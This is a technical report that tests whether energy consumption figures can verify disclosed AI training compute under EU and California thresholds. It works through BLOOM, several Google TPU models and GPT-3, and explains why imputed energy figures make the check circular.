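# Testing energy-based estimates of AI training compute against runs with published energy and FLOP figures

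## How an energy figure becomes a range of FLOPs, and what counts as a test

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations used to train an AI model. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. FLOPs are a total count, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. European law sets a threshold for AI models at 10^25 FLOPs, or ten trillion trillion operations.

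Each of those operations uses electricity, so anyone who knows how much energy a training run consumed can estimate how much computing that energy could have powered. The accuracy of this estimate can be tested because the developers of several language models, including BLOOM (2022), OLMo and Apertus, have published both an energy figure and a FLOP figure for the same run, or enough detail to calculate them. Most of these runs predate 2025 and are a poor guide to current practice, but they are enough to check the conversion. The test converts the energy into a range of FLOPs and checks whether the disclosed FLOPs fall inside it, an outcome called containment here.

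### Why anyone would want an outside check

Two laws now attach duties to training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California enacted the second law, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds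 later.

In both the EU and California, developers estimate their own training compute. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in July 2025, just before the EU rules began to apply. The annex lets providers choose their method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes the state's current transparency rules as consisting mainly of disclosures that developers write themselves. Two newer state laws on AI audits do not require any developer to undergo one. However, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model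 falls under those definitions.

A wrong number can now lead to a fine in the EU. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but enforcement started only on 2 August 2026, according to the timeline in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note last updated in October 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

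Erben and colleagues see two ways for a provider to avoid the threshold: reporting less compute than it used, or not declaring the run at all. An energy check applies only to under-reporting, because a regulator has to know about a run before it can ask for the run's electricity use. For this check, the JRC study proposes inferring hardware hours from the energy consumed in training, calculating FLOPs from those hours, and comparing the result with the provider's declaration. The study describes the check as highly feasible under existing powers but concedes that it cannot detect fraud, because the regulator would only be comparing one set of the provider's numbers with another.

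Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a harder setting, in which governments check on each other and a well-resourced state may be trying to cheat. They judge that it is likely to be difficult to work out what chips are doing from power consumption alone. The conversion described below avoids that difficulty by assuming that the energy went into the declared training run and estimating only how many FLOPs the energy could have powered.

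### From kilowatt-hours to FLOPs

The whole conversion fits on one line:

**training compute = facility energy ÷ PUE ÷ system power per accelerator × peak throughput × utilisation**

To illustrate each step, suppose a data center used 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity while training a model.

Some of that electricity went to cooling or was lost in the equipment that distributes power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total data-center energy divided by the energy delivered to computing equipment, so it is always above 1. With a PUE of 1.2, the energy delivered to computing equipment, called the IT energy, was 12 ÷ 1.2 = 10 GWh, or 3.6 × 10^13 joules.

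The next step converts energy into accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one chip allocated for one hour, whether it is busy or waiting (a GPU-hour, if the chip is a GPU). Accelerators, chips such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, do the arithmetic of training, but the servers around them also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, and a network links the servers. System power per accelerator is the average power of the servers and network during training, divided by the number of accelerators. A watt is a joule per second, so if system power is 1,000 watts per accelerator, 3.6 × 10^13 joules would run one accelerator and its share of the system for 3.6 × 10^10 seconds, or 10 million accelerator-hours. The number of chips can't be worked out from the energy alone, because ten thousand chips running for a thousand hours would use as much energy as five thousand running for two thousand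 hours.

A chip's peak throughput is the highest FLOP/s its manufacturer rates it for in a given number format. Formats with fewer bits allow more operations per second, so the estimate depends on which format the developer used. Erben and colleagues put the peak of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. With that figure, the invented run could have performed at most 3.6 × 10^10 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

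No run reaches peak throughput, because data has to move through a chip's memory and between chips, and some calculations depend on the results of others. The parts of the chip that do arithmetic are therefore idle much of the time. Utilisation is the achieved model FLOP/s divided by peak throughput, averaged here over the whole run. At 40% utilisation, the invented run comes to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is above the European threshold.

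### The ceiling and the two ranges

An outsider would not know that the utilisation was 40%, but could still calculate a ceiling, which is the number of FLOPs that the energy would allow at 100% utilisation. In the example, the ceiling is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs. If the energy figure covers the whole run and the other inputs are right, a declared figure above the ceiling is physically impossible. This check is reliable but not very useful, because a provider that wants to avoid regulation will declare too little compute.

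Testing whether a declared FLOP figure is too low requires assuming a lowest plausible utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models, based on Epoch AI's 2022 article *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The article lists 43% to 52% for large language models trained by a team from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximise utilisation. It also lists 56.5% for Google's LaMDA and a reported 62% for one of Google's software systems. Its low figure, 10%, is one forecaster's subjective guess for a project that does not try hard to optimise. The 20% to 60% range therefore covers most serious training runs, but some could fall outside it, and a poorly optimised run at 15% would fail the test even if every number were reported honestly.

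Averaging over the whole run can lower the figure too, because chips waiting for a repair still draw power. The effect may be small. The JRC study cites an estimate that hardware failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3 (2024), about one every three hours, lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

The **power-known range** applies when system power per accelerator is known. It runs from 20% to 60% of the ceiling, so its top is 3 times its bottom. In the example, that is 7.2 × 10^24 to 2.16 × 10^25 FLOPs.

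Often an outsider knows only which chip the developer used. The **chip-known range** covers this case by adding an assumption about system power, usually based on the chip's thermal design power (TDP), its rated power in watts. Real system power can be higher than the TDP, which excludes the rest of the server and the network, or lower, because a chip in training does not always draw its full rating. The chip-known range therefore assumes a system power of 0.6 to 1.6 times TDP. More power per chip means fewer accelerator-hours from the same energy, so the bottom of the range combines the highest power with the lowest utilisation, and the top combines the lowest power with the highest utilisation. The ratio of top to bottom is (1.6 ÷ 0.6) × (0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 8. If the chip in the example has a TDP of 800 watts, its system power is between 480 and 1,280 watts, and the range is 5.6 × 10^24 to 4.5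 × 10^25 FLOPs.

Unlike the utilisation span, the power span of 0.6 to 1.6 times the chip's TDP has no source. It is a working choice for the tests that follow, so it needs a check against real servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines power readings from a server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory with readings that a cloud company had submitted to a public benchmark. Across nine training workloads, the average draw was 4.6 to 7.8 kilowatts per server, which per GPU is 0.8 to 1.4 times the H100's TDP of 700 watts. A stress test that pushed the processors as hard as possible reached 8.4 kilowatts, or 1.5 times TDP. All of these measurements lie inside the span. The server's nameplate rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.8 times TDP, lies outside it, but no workload reached that level.

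If anything, the span is too wide for this chip. The language-model workloads alone averaged between about 1.06 and 1.39 times TDP, and with those limits the top of the range would be only about 4 times the bottom. But these readings come from one type of GPU, on at most 64 servers, in runs that lasted little more than a day at the longest. Other chips and much larger networks could behave differently, which is the reason for keeping the wider span. The bottom of the range is also cautious because it combines very high power with very low utilisation, which should be rare since busy chips tend to draw more power than idle ones.

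Ranges this wide could hide substantial under-reporting. The invented run used 1.44 × 10^25 FLOPs, but its developer could declare 8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, and the figure would still fall within the power-known range. If only the chip were known, even 6 × 10^24 would fall within the range. In the worst case, the developer of a run at the top of the chip-known range could report an eighth of its true compute and stay within it. The Commission's 30% margin is much narrower. It allows a reported 10^25 to stand for anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25, a ratio of just under 2. An energy check therefore cannot enforce that margin, and can at best catch large discrepancies.

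### Where the disclosed FLOPs come from

The published FLOP figure is also an estimate, because developers calculate the total number of operations rather than counting them one at a time. They have two methods for calculating it.

The more common one for language models starts from the model's design:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, that it processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOPs that training takes per parameter per token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. Epoch AI explains that this requires two calculations for each layer, one for its weights and one for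 its inputs, and that each takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOPs, for a total of 6.

The European Commission works through several examples in its annex. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, it calculates training compute as 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. It counts repeated text every time it is used, so for another model, which was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, it uses a figure of about 10 trillion tokens.

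For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, the formula should include only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text, though this is usually a small share of the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024), Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. Some authors and software tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, since chips can perform both in a single instruction, so their totals are half the usual figure.

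The other, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by time, peak throughput and utilisation. The Commission uses it for an image generator whose documentation gives 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and the Commission's assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOPs. The same GPU-hours would give 4.3 × 10^22 FLOPs at 20% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^23 at 60%.

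This is the energy conversion formula without its first two steps. An energy figure is an indirect way to find accelerator-hours, so it adds nothing when the accelerator-hours are already known. This causes most of the trouble with using the published runs as tests.

Erben and colleagues, again relying on Epoch AI's work, report that the two counts differ by at most a factor of about two. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough information for both counts, the JRC study finds that they differ by a factor of 1.4, plus or minus 0.68. The upper end of that spread is slightly above 2, so the factor of two is better read as a rule of thumb than as a hard limit. A disclosed figure that lands a little outside a calculated range is weak evidence of anything. The JRC study suggests that regulators treat a mismatch as a sign of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as more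 than tenfold.

### Model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs

Chips often execute more operations than the training algorithm requires. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. To save memory, developers often discard many activations and have the chips recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them once adds a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, an increase of a third. Repeating training steps after a crash adds further operations.

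A training run has two FLOP totals. Model FLOPs are the operations the training algorithm requires, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips executed, including repeated ones. The European Commission does not require providers to count operations used to recompute activations to save memory, so a provider can correctly declare 10^25 FLOPs for a run in which its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25.

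The electricity used covers all 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs, including repeated operations. The conversion still works as long as utilisation refers to model FLOPs, as defined above. With the ceiling of 3.6 × 10^25 from the earlier example, the declared 10^25 corresponds to a utilisation of 28%, which is inside the range. But a developer might publish a utilisation figure that counts repeated operations, which here would be 42% of peak throughput. Multiplying the ceiling by 42% gives 1.5 × 10^25, which makes a correct declaration look a third too low.

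The energy and FLOP figures can also differ in which work they count as part of the run. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, even for samples they later discarded. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. An electricity meter doesn't separate these kinds of work, so if the energy figure covers a whole project and the FLOP figure covers only the final run, the calculated range will be too high, and an accurate declaration may fall below it.

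### When the accelerator-hours cancel

Whether containment is meaningful depends on where the energy figure came from. Measured energy comes from power readings taken during training, while imputed energy is calculated from accelerator-hours or FLOPs and an assumed power. Imputed figures are common. Newkirk and colleagues describe the standard method as multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's TDP and an assumed PUE, and they note that power readings are usually impossible to retrieve months or years after a run. Meta used GPU-hours and TDP for its Llama models.

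Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include both the computational resources used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If the energy is unknown, the provider may estimate it from information about the computational resources. A regulator who compares the two entries may therefore not have an independent check on either, because both may come from the same information.

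A few lines of algebra show why. Let *T* be the accelerator-seconds of a run, *P* the assumed system power per accelerator, *H* the peak throughput and *U* the utilisation that the developer reports. The developer imputes the facility energy as

*T* × *P* × PUE

and calculates the disclosed FLOPs from the hardware as

*T* × *H* × *U*.

Now convert the energy back, with the same PUE and power. Dividing by PUE and by *P* leaves *T*, so the power-known range is

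*T* × *H* × 0.2 to *T* × *H* × 0.6.

The disclosed FLOPs fall inside this range whenever *U* is between 0.2 and 0.6, whatever the value of *T*, because the accelerator-hours cancel. A disclosed figure inside the range therefore shows only that utilisation was within the assumed bounds.

This would be harmless if everyone reported accelerator-hours correctly, but an under-reporting developer would change that very figure. The invented run used 10 million accelerator-hours and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOPs. If its developer claimed 1 million hours instead, the imputed energy would drop to 1.2 GWh and the declared compute to 1.44 × 10^24 FLOPs. The power-known range would also drop, to between 7.2 × 10^23 and 2.16 × 10^24 FLOPs, so the false declaration would fall well inside it.

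The chip-known range is an even weaker test. If the developer imputed the energy from TDP alone, the range runs from *T* × *H* × 0.2 ÷ 1.6 to *T* × *H* × 0.6 ÷ 0.6, which is 12.5% to 100% of what the chips could do at their peak, so practically any real run would pass.

Calculations from measured energy can also be circular. Suppose a developer metered its servers and published the energy, and an outsider calculates system power by dividing that energy by the run's accelerator-hours. Dividing the energy by this power just gives the accelerator-hours back, so the measured energy has no effect on the result. For the measurement to matter, the power figure has to come from somewhere else, such as a benchmark on the same kind of server or separate readings from the same cluster.

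Developers combine these methods in different ways, so containment has to be read differently from one run to the next:

| Source of the energy figure | Source of the disclosed FLOPs | What containment shows |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings, with system power from a separate source | 6 × parameters × tokens | The conversion gives a correct range for this run |
| Power readings, with system power derived from the same energy and the run's accelerator-hours | 6 × parameters × tokens | The accelerator-hours fit the model's size and data at 20% to 60% utilisation |
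| Accelerator-hours × assumed power | 6 × parameters × tokens | The same: accelerator-hours fit size and data, and energy adds nothing |
| Accelerator-hours × assumed power | The same accelerator-hours × utilisation | The developer's utilisation figure was between 20% and 60% |
| FLOPs ÷ assumed FLOPs per joule | Either method | The developer's assumption about efficiency was close to the outsider's |

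The middle rows check whether different counting methods agree, which Erben and colleagues recommend doing in any case. This check has some use even though it does not involve electricity, because a developer that falsified its accelerator-hours but forgot to adjust its token count could fail it.

Rules that required meter readings would move more runs into the top row. The Commission has taken a step toward such rules by ordering a study on how to measure AI's energy use in training and operation. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes the study as preparation for a possible common framework under the AI Act.

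## BLOOM: a 2022 run with both a calculated energy total and power readings

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, an open collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it between March and July 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The team took power readings on the machine, but the energy total most people quote for BLOOM was calculated rather than taken from those readings. The published material supports at least four different energy figures for the run, and not all of them are consistent with the disclosed FLOPs.

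### The 433 MWh total is a multiplication

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that the final training run took 1,082,990 GPU-hours on NVIDIA A100s, using an average of 384 GPUs over 118 days. It lists the total energy as 433,196 kWh, which is exactly 1,082,990 GPU-hours times 400 watts, the A100's TDP.

They say they used the TDP because they could not track power in real time for the whole run, and they defend the choice by noting that GPU utilisation was close to 100%. This must be a different measure from utilisation as defined here, presumably the share of time in which the GPUs were doing anything. The total covers only the GPUs.

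The 433 MWh figure is imputed from GPU-hours and an assumed GPU power, although people often treat it as a measurement. GENCI, the public body that owns Jean Zay, gives it as the run's "total energy consumption" in its announcement *Bloom* (2022). Meta's recalculation for BLOOM in *LLaMA* (2023) starts from the same kinds of inputs, so it can't confirm the figure.

### What the power readings add

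Luccioni and colleagues also measured the power draw of the part of Jean Zay that holds the A100s, in three states. With the servers switched off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW. Training BLOOM added another 109 kW on average, for a total of 200 kW.

Dividing the GPU-hours by 384 gives a run of about 2,820 hours, slightly less than 118 full days. One likely reason for the difference is that the engineers moved the training to half as many servers on 4 July, near the end, according to their notes on the run, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*. At 200 kW, 2,820 hours comes to 564 MWh, 30% more than the published total.

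This total extrapolates a measurement of average power to nearly four months, so it is not a meter reading for the whole run either. It is right only if the measured power was typical of the run. Outages matter little, since ten hours with the servers idle would lower the total by about 1 MWh.

Luccioni and colleagues instead kept the 433,196 kWh and added 256,646 kWh of what they call idle consumption, which is the 27 kW and the 64 kW multiplied by the length of the run. The sum is about 690 MWh, 22% more than the total from the power readings. It counts the GPUs' idle draw twice, because both the 400-watt rating per GPU and the 64 kW for idle servers already include it.

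The power figures show the size of the error. At 400 watts each, 384 GPUs would draw 154 kW, but the measured increase from idling to training was only 109 kW. The 45 kW difference is 116 watts per GPU. Idle draw may not account for all of it, because the GPUs may have averaged less than their rating. If they had drawn 154 kW, only 19 kW of the measured total would remain for everything else in the 48 servers. That is about 400 watts per server for two 32-core processors, 512 GB of memory and the fans, which looks low. The TDP was probably a little too high for the GPUs, but leaving out the rest of the system was a larger error and made the total too low.

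It is also unclear how many GPUs the 200 kW covers. BigScience's planning paper, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), describes a dedicated partition of 52 servers with eight A100s each, including four spare servers. Training therefore used 384 of the 416 GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues attribute their readings to the A100 partition, which may include the spares. The 200 kW works out to 521 watts per GPU if it covers 384 GPUs, or 481 if it covers all 416.

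The better divisor is 384, because the recorded GPU-hours count only the GPUs in use. Dividing those hours among 416 GPUs would give 108 days instead of 118. If the readings included four idle spare servers, those would account for only about 5 kW, and the figure would drop from 521 watts to 508.

System power is 521 watts, or 1.3 times the A100's TDP. That figure includes some power for cooling, which system power should exclude. Luccioni and colleagues give Jean Zay's PUE as 1.2, and dividing by it leaves 434 watts, or about 1.1 times TDP. Both ratios are well within the assumed range of 0.6 to 1.6, which had previously been checked only against H100 servers.

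### Do BLOOM's FLOPs fall inside the range?

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give the model's exact size as 176.247 billion parameters and its training data as 366 billion tokens. The dataset held about 341 billion tokens. The team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text after new research suggested that large models should train on more data. The model card that BigScience (2022) published also has 366 billion. Training compute is therefore

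6 × 1.762 × 10^11 × 3.66 × 10^11 ≈ 3.87 × 10^23 FLOPs,

or about one twenty-sixth of the European threshold. Leaving out the repeated text would lower the count by 7%. The planning paper had budgeted 4,500 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 10^15 FLOP/s sustained for a day. The final count comes to 4,480, so the team hit its target to within 1%.

An A100's peak throughput is 312 trillion FLOP/s in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that BigScience used. Dividing 564 MWh by 521 watts per GPU gives back 1.08 million GPU-hours, which at peak throughput sets a ceiling of 1.22 × 10^24 FLOPs. The disclosed FLOPs fall within the power-known range of 2.4 × 10^23 to 7.3 × 10^23 and correspond to a utilisation of 32%.

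The 200 kW appears in both the energy and the system power, so it cancels. The result therefore confirms only that BLOOM's GPU-hours are consistent with its size and training data.

The power reading does make a difference in the chip-known range, because system power there comes from the TDP. At 240 to 640 watts per GPU, 564 MWh gives 2.0 × 10^23 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, which again includes the disclosed figure. But this range is so wide that the disclosed figure would fall outside it only if the measured power had been nearly twice as high or less than a quarter as high.

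The same conversion should be applied to the other energy figures, since an outsider could easily have used any of them. The 2022 *BLOOM* paper gives another in the form of an earlier emissions estimate, with 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the energy used in training and 45 tonnes from idle equipment. At the paper's 57 grams per kWh for French electricity, the 70-tonne total corresponds to about 1,230 MWh. The later study by Luccioni and colleagues lowered the idle estimate to 14.6 tonnes.

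| Energy figure | Where it comes from | Power-known range at 521 W | Implied utilisation | Chip-known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 433 MWh | GPU-hours × TDP | 1.9–5.6 × 10^23 | 41% | 1.5–12 × 10^23 |
| 564 MWh | 200 kW × 2,820 hours | 2.4–7.3 × 10^23 | 32% | 2.0–16 × 10^23 |
| 690 MWh | GPU-hours × TDP, plus idle consumption | 3.0–8.9 × 10^23 | 26% | 2.4–19 × 10^23 |
| 1,230 MWh | Emissions in the 2022 paper | 5.3–16 × 10^23 | 15% | 4.3–34 × 10^23 |

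With the first three figures, 3.87 × 10^23 falls inside both ranges. Using the published 433 MWh lowers the estimates by 23% compared with using the readings. (Converting it at its own 400 watts per GPU gives the original GPU-hours, and so the same range as the 564 MWh.) Using the double-counted 690 MWh raises the estimates by 22%. Both errors are small compared with the width of the range.

The 1,230 MWh figure wrongly suggests that BLOOM's developers under-reported their compute, because the disclosed FLOPs fall below both ranges. Dividing the energy by Jean Zay's PUE would lower the chip-known range just enough to include them. The figure can't be right for this partition, because it would require an average of about 435 kW, more than twice the measured power. A regulator with only the emissions estimate would not have known the figure was wrong.

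Emissions are a poor starting point because converting them to energy requires knowing which electricity the developer used. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50 to 80 tonnes, and attributes the difference to its assumptions about the training location and the local electricity mix.

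### Why the reported speed is half as high again as the average

An outsider might try to narrow the range with the team's reported throughput. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues report 156 trillion FLOP/s per GPU in the fastest configuration, half of peak. GENCI describes the same number as sustained performance. Multiplying it by BLOOM's GPU-hours gives 6.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, 57% more than the count from parameters and tokens.

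Each GPU averaged 99 trillion FLOP/s over the whole run, which is the 32% utilisation given above. The published details are enough to explain the gap.

Most of it is recomputation, because BigScience's software counted hardware FLOPs. The engineers' notes include a log entry from late in the run that shows 149.77 trillion FLOP/s, with each training step taking 104.7 seconds. A step processed 4.19 million tokens on 384 GPUs, so in model FLOPs the speed was

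6 × 1.762 × 10^11 × 4.19 × 10^6 ÷ (104.7 × 384) ≈ 110 trillion FLOP/s per GPU,

or 35% of peak. Counting 6 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 8 would reduce 149.77 to 112. The small remainder probably reflects the software's more thorough count of operations, which Le Scao, Wang and colleagues mention in the planning paper.

Lost time accounts for the rest. At 104.7 seconds per step, 366 billion tokens would have taken about 2,540 hours, but the run took 2,820. Some of the 280-hour difference came from a slow start. The team began with small batches of text and enlarged them over roughly the first 20 billion tokens, and at the beginning the GPUs ran at only 73 trillion hardware FLOP/s. If they averaged half speed during this phase, as assumed in the notes, the slow start would have added about 140 hours.

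*The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, published by Hugging Face, which led the project, reports one or two GPU failures a week. The team saved its progress every three hours, so each failure lost about an hour and a half of training on average, or 25 to 50 hours over the whole run. Other problems, including a software bug and full disks, stopped the work for 5 to 10 hours at a time. Regular tests and saving the model also took time. The planning paper had allowed about 10% for downtime and inefficiencies, and the actual figure was 10%.

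An energy check needs the average utilisation over the whole run. A regulator who instead relied on the team's "half of peak" figure and assumed a utilisation of 45% to 50% would have calculated a much narrower range, 5.5 × 10^23 to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOPs, which is far from the correct figure.

### What a site meter would have recorded

These calculations cover only the final run, but BigScience also used Jean Zay to train and evaluate other models. Luccioni and colleagues estimate that the whole project used about 1,163 MWh, counting only the GPUs. The final run accounts for 37% of that. Another 23% went to a model with 104 billion parameters, which engineers spent months trying to train. Hugging Face's account describes that effort as a complete failure. Smaller models took most of the rest, and evaluating models took 4%.

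Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider could leave the failed model and the evaluations out of its declared compute, but a meter would include their energy. If a regulator treated the project's 1,163 MWh as the final run's energy and converted it at 521 watts per A100, the power-known range would be 5.0 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. BLOOM's correct figure of 3.87 × 10^23 would fall below this range and slightly below the chip-known range. A real meter would have made the mismatch worse because it would also have included the energy used by the servers, the network and the cooling.

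A meter for all of Jean Zay would have been even worse, because other researchers were also using the machine. A presentation by Medeiros (2023) lists 2,712 older V100 GPUs and 440 A100s at the site in April 2023. BLOOM's 384 GPUs would have been about an eighth of the combined total.

The meter's position makes a big difference here because most of BigScience's other experiments ran on the V100s, and the final run used about 87% of the project's A100 hours. A meter on the A100 partition alone would have picked up little of the project's other work, so BLOOM would have passed even if the regulator had attributed all of the project's A100 use to the final run.

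## Google's TPU models and GPT-3: measured power and measured throughput

Google has published measured power and speed for several of its older language models, along with the chips used, training time, energy and total FLOPs. It trained these models on its own tensor processing units (TPUs), so their figures test the conversion on hardware quite different from BLOOM's A100s. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) collected the figures and added those for OpenAI's GPT-3, which was trained on NVIDIA's V100, an older GPU than the A100.

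The Google models are T5, a general-purpose language model; Meena, a chatbot; GShard-600B, a translation model; and Switch Transformer, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. The last two are mixture-of-experts models and use only a tiny part of the network for each token.

| Run | Chips | Days | System power per chip | Speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | PUE | Energy | Disclosed FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
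| T5 (2019) | 512 TPU v3 | 20 | 310 W | 45.6 | 1.12 | 85.7 MWh | 4.05 × 10^22 |
| Meena (2019) | 1,024 TPU v3 | 30 | 289 W | 42.3 | 1.09 | 232 MWh | 1.12 × 10^23 |
| GShard-600B (2020) | 1,024 TPU v3 | 3.1 | 288 W | 48.0 | 1.09 | 24.1 MWh | 1.33 × 10^22 |
| Switch Transformer (2020) | 1,024 TPU v3 | 27 | 245 W | 34.4 | 1.10 | 179 MWh | 8.22 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 10,000 V100 | 14.8 | 330 W | 24.6 | 1.10 | 1,287 MWh | 3.14 × 10^23 |

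### From T5's energy to its FLOPs

Training T5 used 85.7 MWh at a PUE of 1.12, so the IT equipment used 76.5 MWh, or 2.75 × 10^11 joules. At 310 watts per chip, that would run one TPU for 8.9 × 10^8 seconds, or about 247,000 chip-hours. (The 512 chips and 20 days in the table give 245,760, so the difference is rounding.) A TPU v3 has a peak throughput of 123 trillion FLOP/s, so the chips could have performed at most 1.09 × 10^23 FLOPs.

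The power-known range is 20% to 60% of that, or 2.2 × 10^22 to 6.6 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google's figure of 4.05 × 10^22 FLOPs falls within this range and corresponds to a utilisation of 37%.

An outsider who knew only the chip would start from its TDP of 450 watts and assume a system power of 270 to 720 watts. The chip-known range is then 9.4 × 10^21 to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs, which also includes the disclosed figure. The same steps for the other runs give:

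| Run | Power-known range | Disclosed FLOPs | Implied utilisation | Chip-known range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 2.2–6.6 × 10^22 | 4.05 × 10^22 | 37% | 0.94–7.5 × 10^22 |
| Meena | 0.65–2.0 × 10^23 | 1.12 × 10^23 | 34% | 0.26–2.1 × 10^23 |
| GShard-600B | 0.68–2.0 × 10^22 | 1.33 × 10^22 | 39% | 0.27–2.2 × 10^22 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.59–1.8 × 10^23 | 8.22 × 10^22 | 28% | 0.20–1.6 × 10^23 |
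| GPT-3 | 3.2–9.6 × 10^23 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 19.7% | 2.2–18 × 10^23 |

All four Google runs fall inside both ranges. GPT-3 falls just below the power-known range, by less than 2%, but inside the chip-known range.

Switch Transformer passes the chip-known test even though its system power of 245 watts is only 0.54 times TDP, below the test's assumed minimum of 0.6. The other three TPU runs are between 0.64 and 0.69. The assumed range of 0.6 to 1.6 times TDP fitted the A100 and H100 servers comfortably, but it is too high for this chip.

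### Both Google totals depend on the same chip-hours

Google measured power for the whole system, including memory, fans, the host processor and the network interface. It measured speed with an internal profiling tool that divides the operations a program executes by its running time. Google then multiplied both measurements by the same chip-hours to get its energy and FLOP totals, so the chip-hours cancel and T5's implied utilisation of 37% is 45.6 ÷ 123.

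The FLOP totals may also be somewhat high. The profiler counts executed operations, which would include any recomputed activations, so the totals may be hardware FLOPs. Multiplying a profiled speed by the full training time assumes the chips never stopped or slowed down.

The ratio of speed to power is more informative because it doesn't depend on chip-hours. The TPU v3 runs ranged from 140 billion FLOPs per joule (Switch Transformer) to 167 billion (GShard-600B), a spread of 19%. Their speeds varied by 40%, but the slowest run also drew the least power. GPT-3 achieved 75 billion FLOPs per joule on V100s.

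In these measurements, the TPU v3 was twice as efficient as the V100, although the V100 should be about 1.5 times as efficient as the TPU v3 based on the manufacturers' ratings for peak throughput and TDP. Peak throughput is also misleading for newer chips. According to *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the next generation of TPU, the A100's peak is 1.13 times the TPU v4's, yet the TPU v4 was 1.15 to 1.67 times faster in tests with equal numbers of chips.

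*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection to estimating FLOPs from energy: the two can be uncorrelated, because fetching data from main memory uses far more energy than arithmetic. The paper puts a memory access at 1,300 picojoules and a 16-bit FLOP at 0.21 picojoules. T5 used about 7 picojoules of IT energy per FLOP, so if 0.21 is roughly right for its chips, arithmetic accounted for only a few percent of the electricity. The rest of the electricity use depends on the hardware and on how a program moves its data.

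FLOPs per joule vary widely when the energy covers more than AI. In sample weeks from 2019 to 2021, machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the FLOPs at Google but only 10% to 15% of the company's energy. Machine learning must therefore have performed at least 13 times as many FLOPs per joule as everything else. The four TPU v3 runs varied much less because they were all large language models on the same chip.

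### GPT-3's energy comes from its FLOPs

OpenAI published a total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs for GPT-3, which matches 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens. It also told Patterson's team privately that each V100 ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s and 330 watts, and that the data center's PUE was 1.10. The team did not receive a figure for the training time.

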